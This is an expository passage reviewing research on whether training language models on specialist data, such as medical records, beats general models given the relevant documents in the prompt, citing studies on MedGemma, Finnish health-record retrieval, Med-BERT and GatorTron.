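For a model of fixed size, training on specialist text improves performance on that subject. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) compares models whose pretraining data included a few percent specialist text throughout with models trained on that text only in later fine-tuning. Including it in pretraining lowered the final loss on the specialist text more than adding general tokens or parameters did. But *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), which examined Qwen models adapted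 to code and mathematics, finds that such gains rarely carry over to other tasks.

Models trained on specialist data also have to compete with general models, which improve every few months. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) reports that small general models tended to outperform medical ones, especially at answering questions. Continued training on a specialist subject can even make a model worse at predicting text from that subject, according to earlier work cited in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026).

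### Supplying the document instead of training on it

A developer who wants a model to use specialist facts can train it on specialist data or put the relevant document in the prompt. *MedMeta* (2026) tests both approaches by having models write the conclusions of medical meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. It compares Google's Gemma with MedGemma, a version adapted to medicine. When the models relied on memory, automatic judges rated MedGemma's conclusions significantly higher, by 0.40 points. When the models received source material, neither experts nor the automatic judges found a significant difference.

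*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) found a similar result when it tested open models on questions about individual patients' records. The general model Llama 3.1 70B answered 96.4% of questions correctly for the shortest quarter of records and 93.8% for the longest. Llama-Poro 2 70B, a version adapted to Finnish, fell from 92.6% to 6.2% because the longest records exceeded its input limit. For this task, reading the whole record mattered far more than specialised training.

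These results distinguish the specific facts in private data from the general knowledge in it. A patient's allergy or a clause in a contract appears nowhere in public text, but the hospital or law firm can give it to the model when someone asks about it. Training the model on it would be less reliable, because models need many exposures to remember a fact, and the fact may change. Private documents that explain general medicine or contract law mostly repeat what is already in textbooks and public court decisions.

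Patterns across many private records are harder to replace, because no prompt can hold millions of patient histories. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review, describes Med-BERT, which learned from the coded diagnoses of 28.5 million patients. Its developers reported that this pretraining improved disease prediction by 1.2% to 6.1%, measured by how well the model ranked patients with the disease above those without it. The gain was largest when few labelled examples were available. The review also covers GatorTron, an 8.9-billion-parameter model trained mostly on hospital notes. GatorTron improved on earlier clinical models, but those were much smaller, so its results don't isolate the value of the notes.

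Recent general models may be reaching this limit. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) tested ten proprietary and open models on invented patient records. Scores roughly followed general ability, but the four best models at diagnosis scored within 0.06 of one another on a 0-to-1 scale, and none came close to a perfect score. Training on real records with known outcomes might help where greater general ability no longer does. Testing this would require comparing two versions of a strong general model, one trained with such records and one without, with the same patient documents in both models' prompts.
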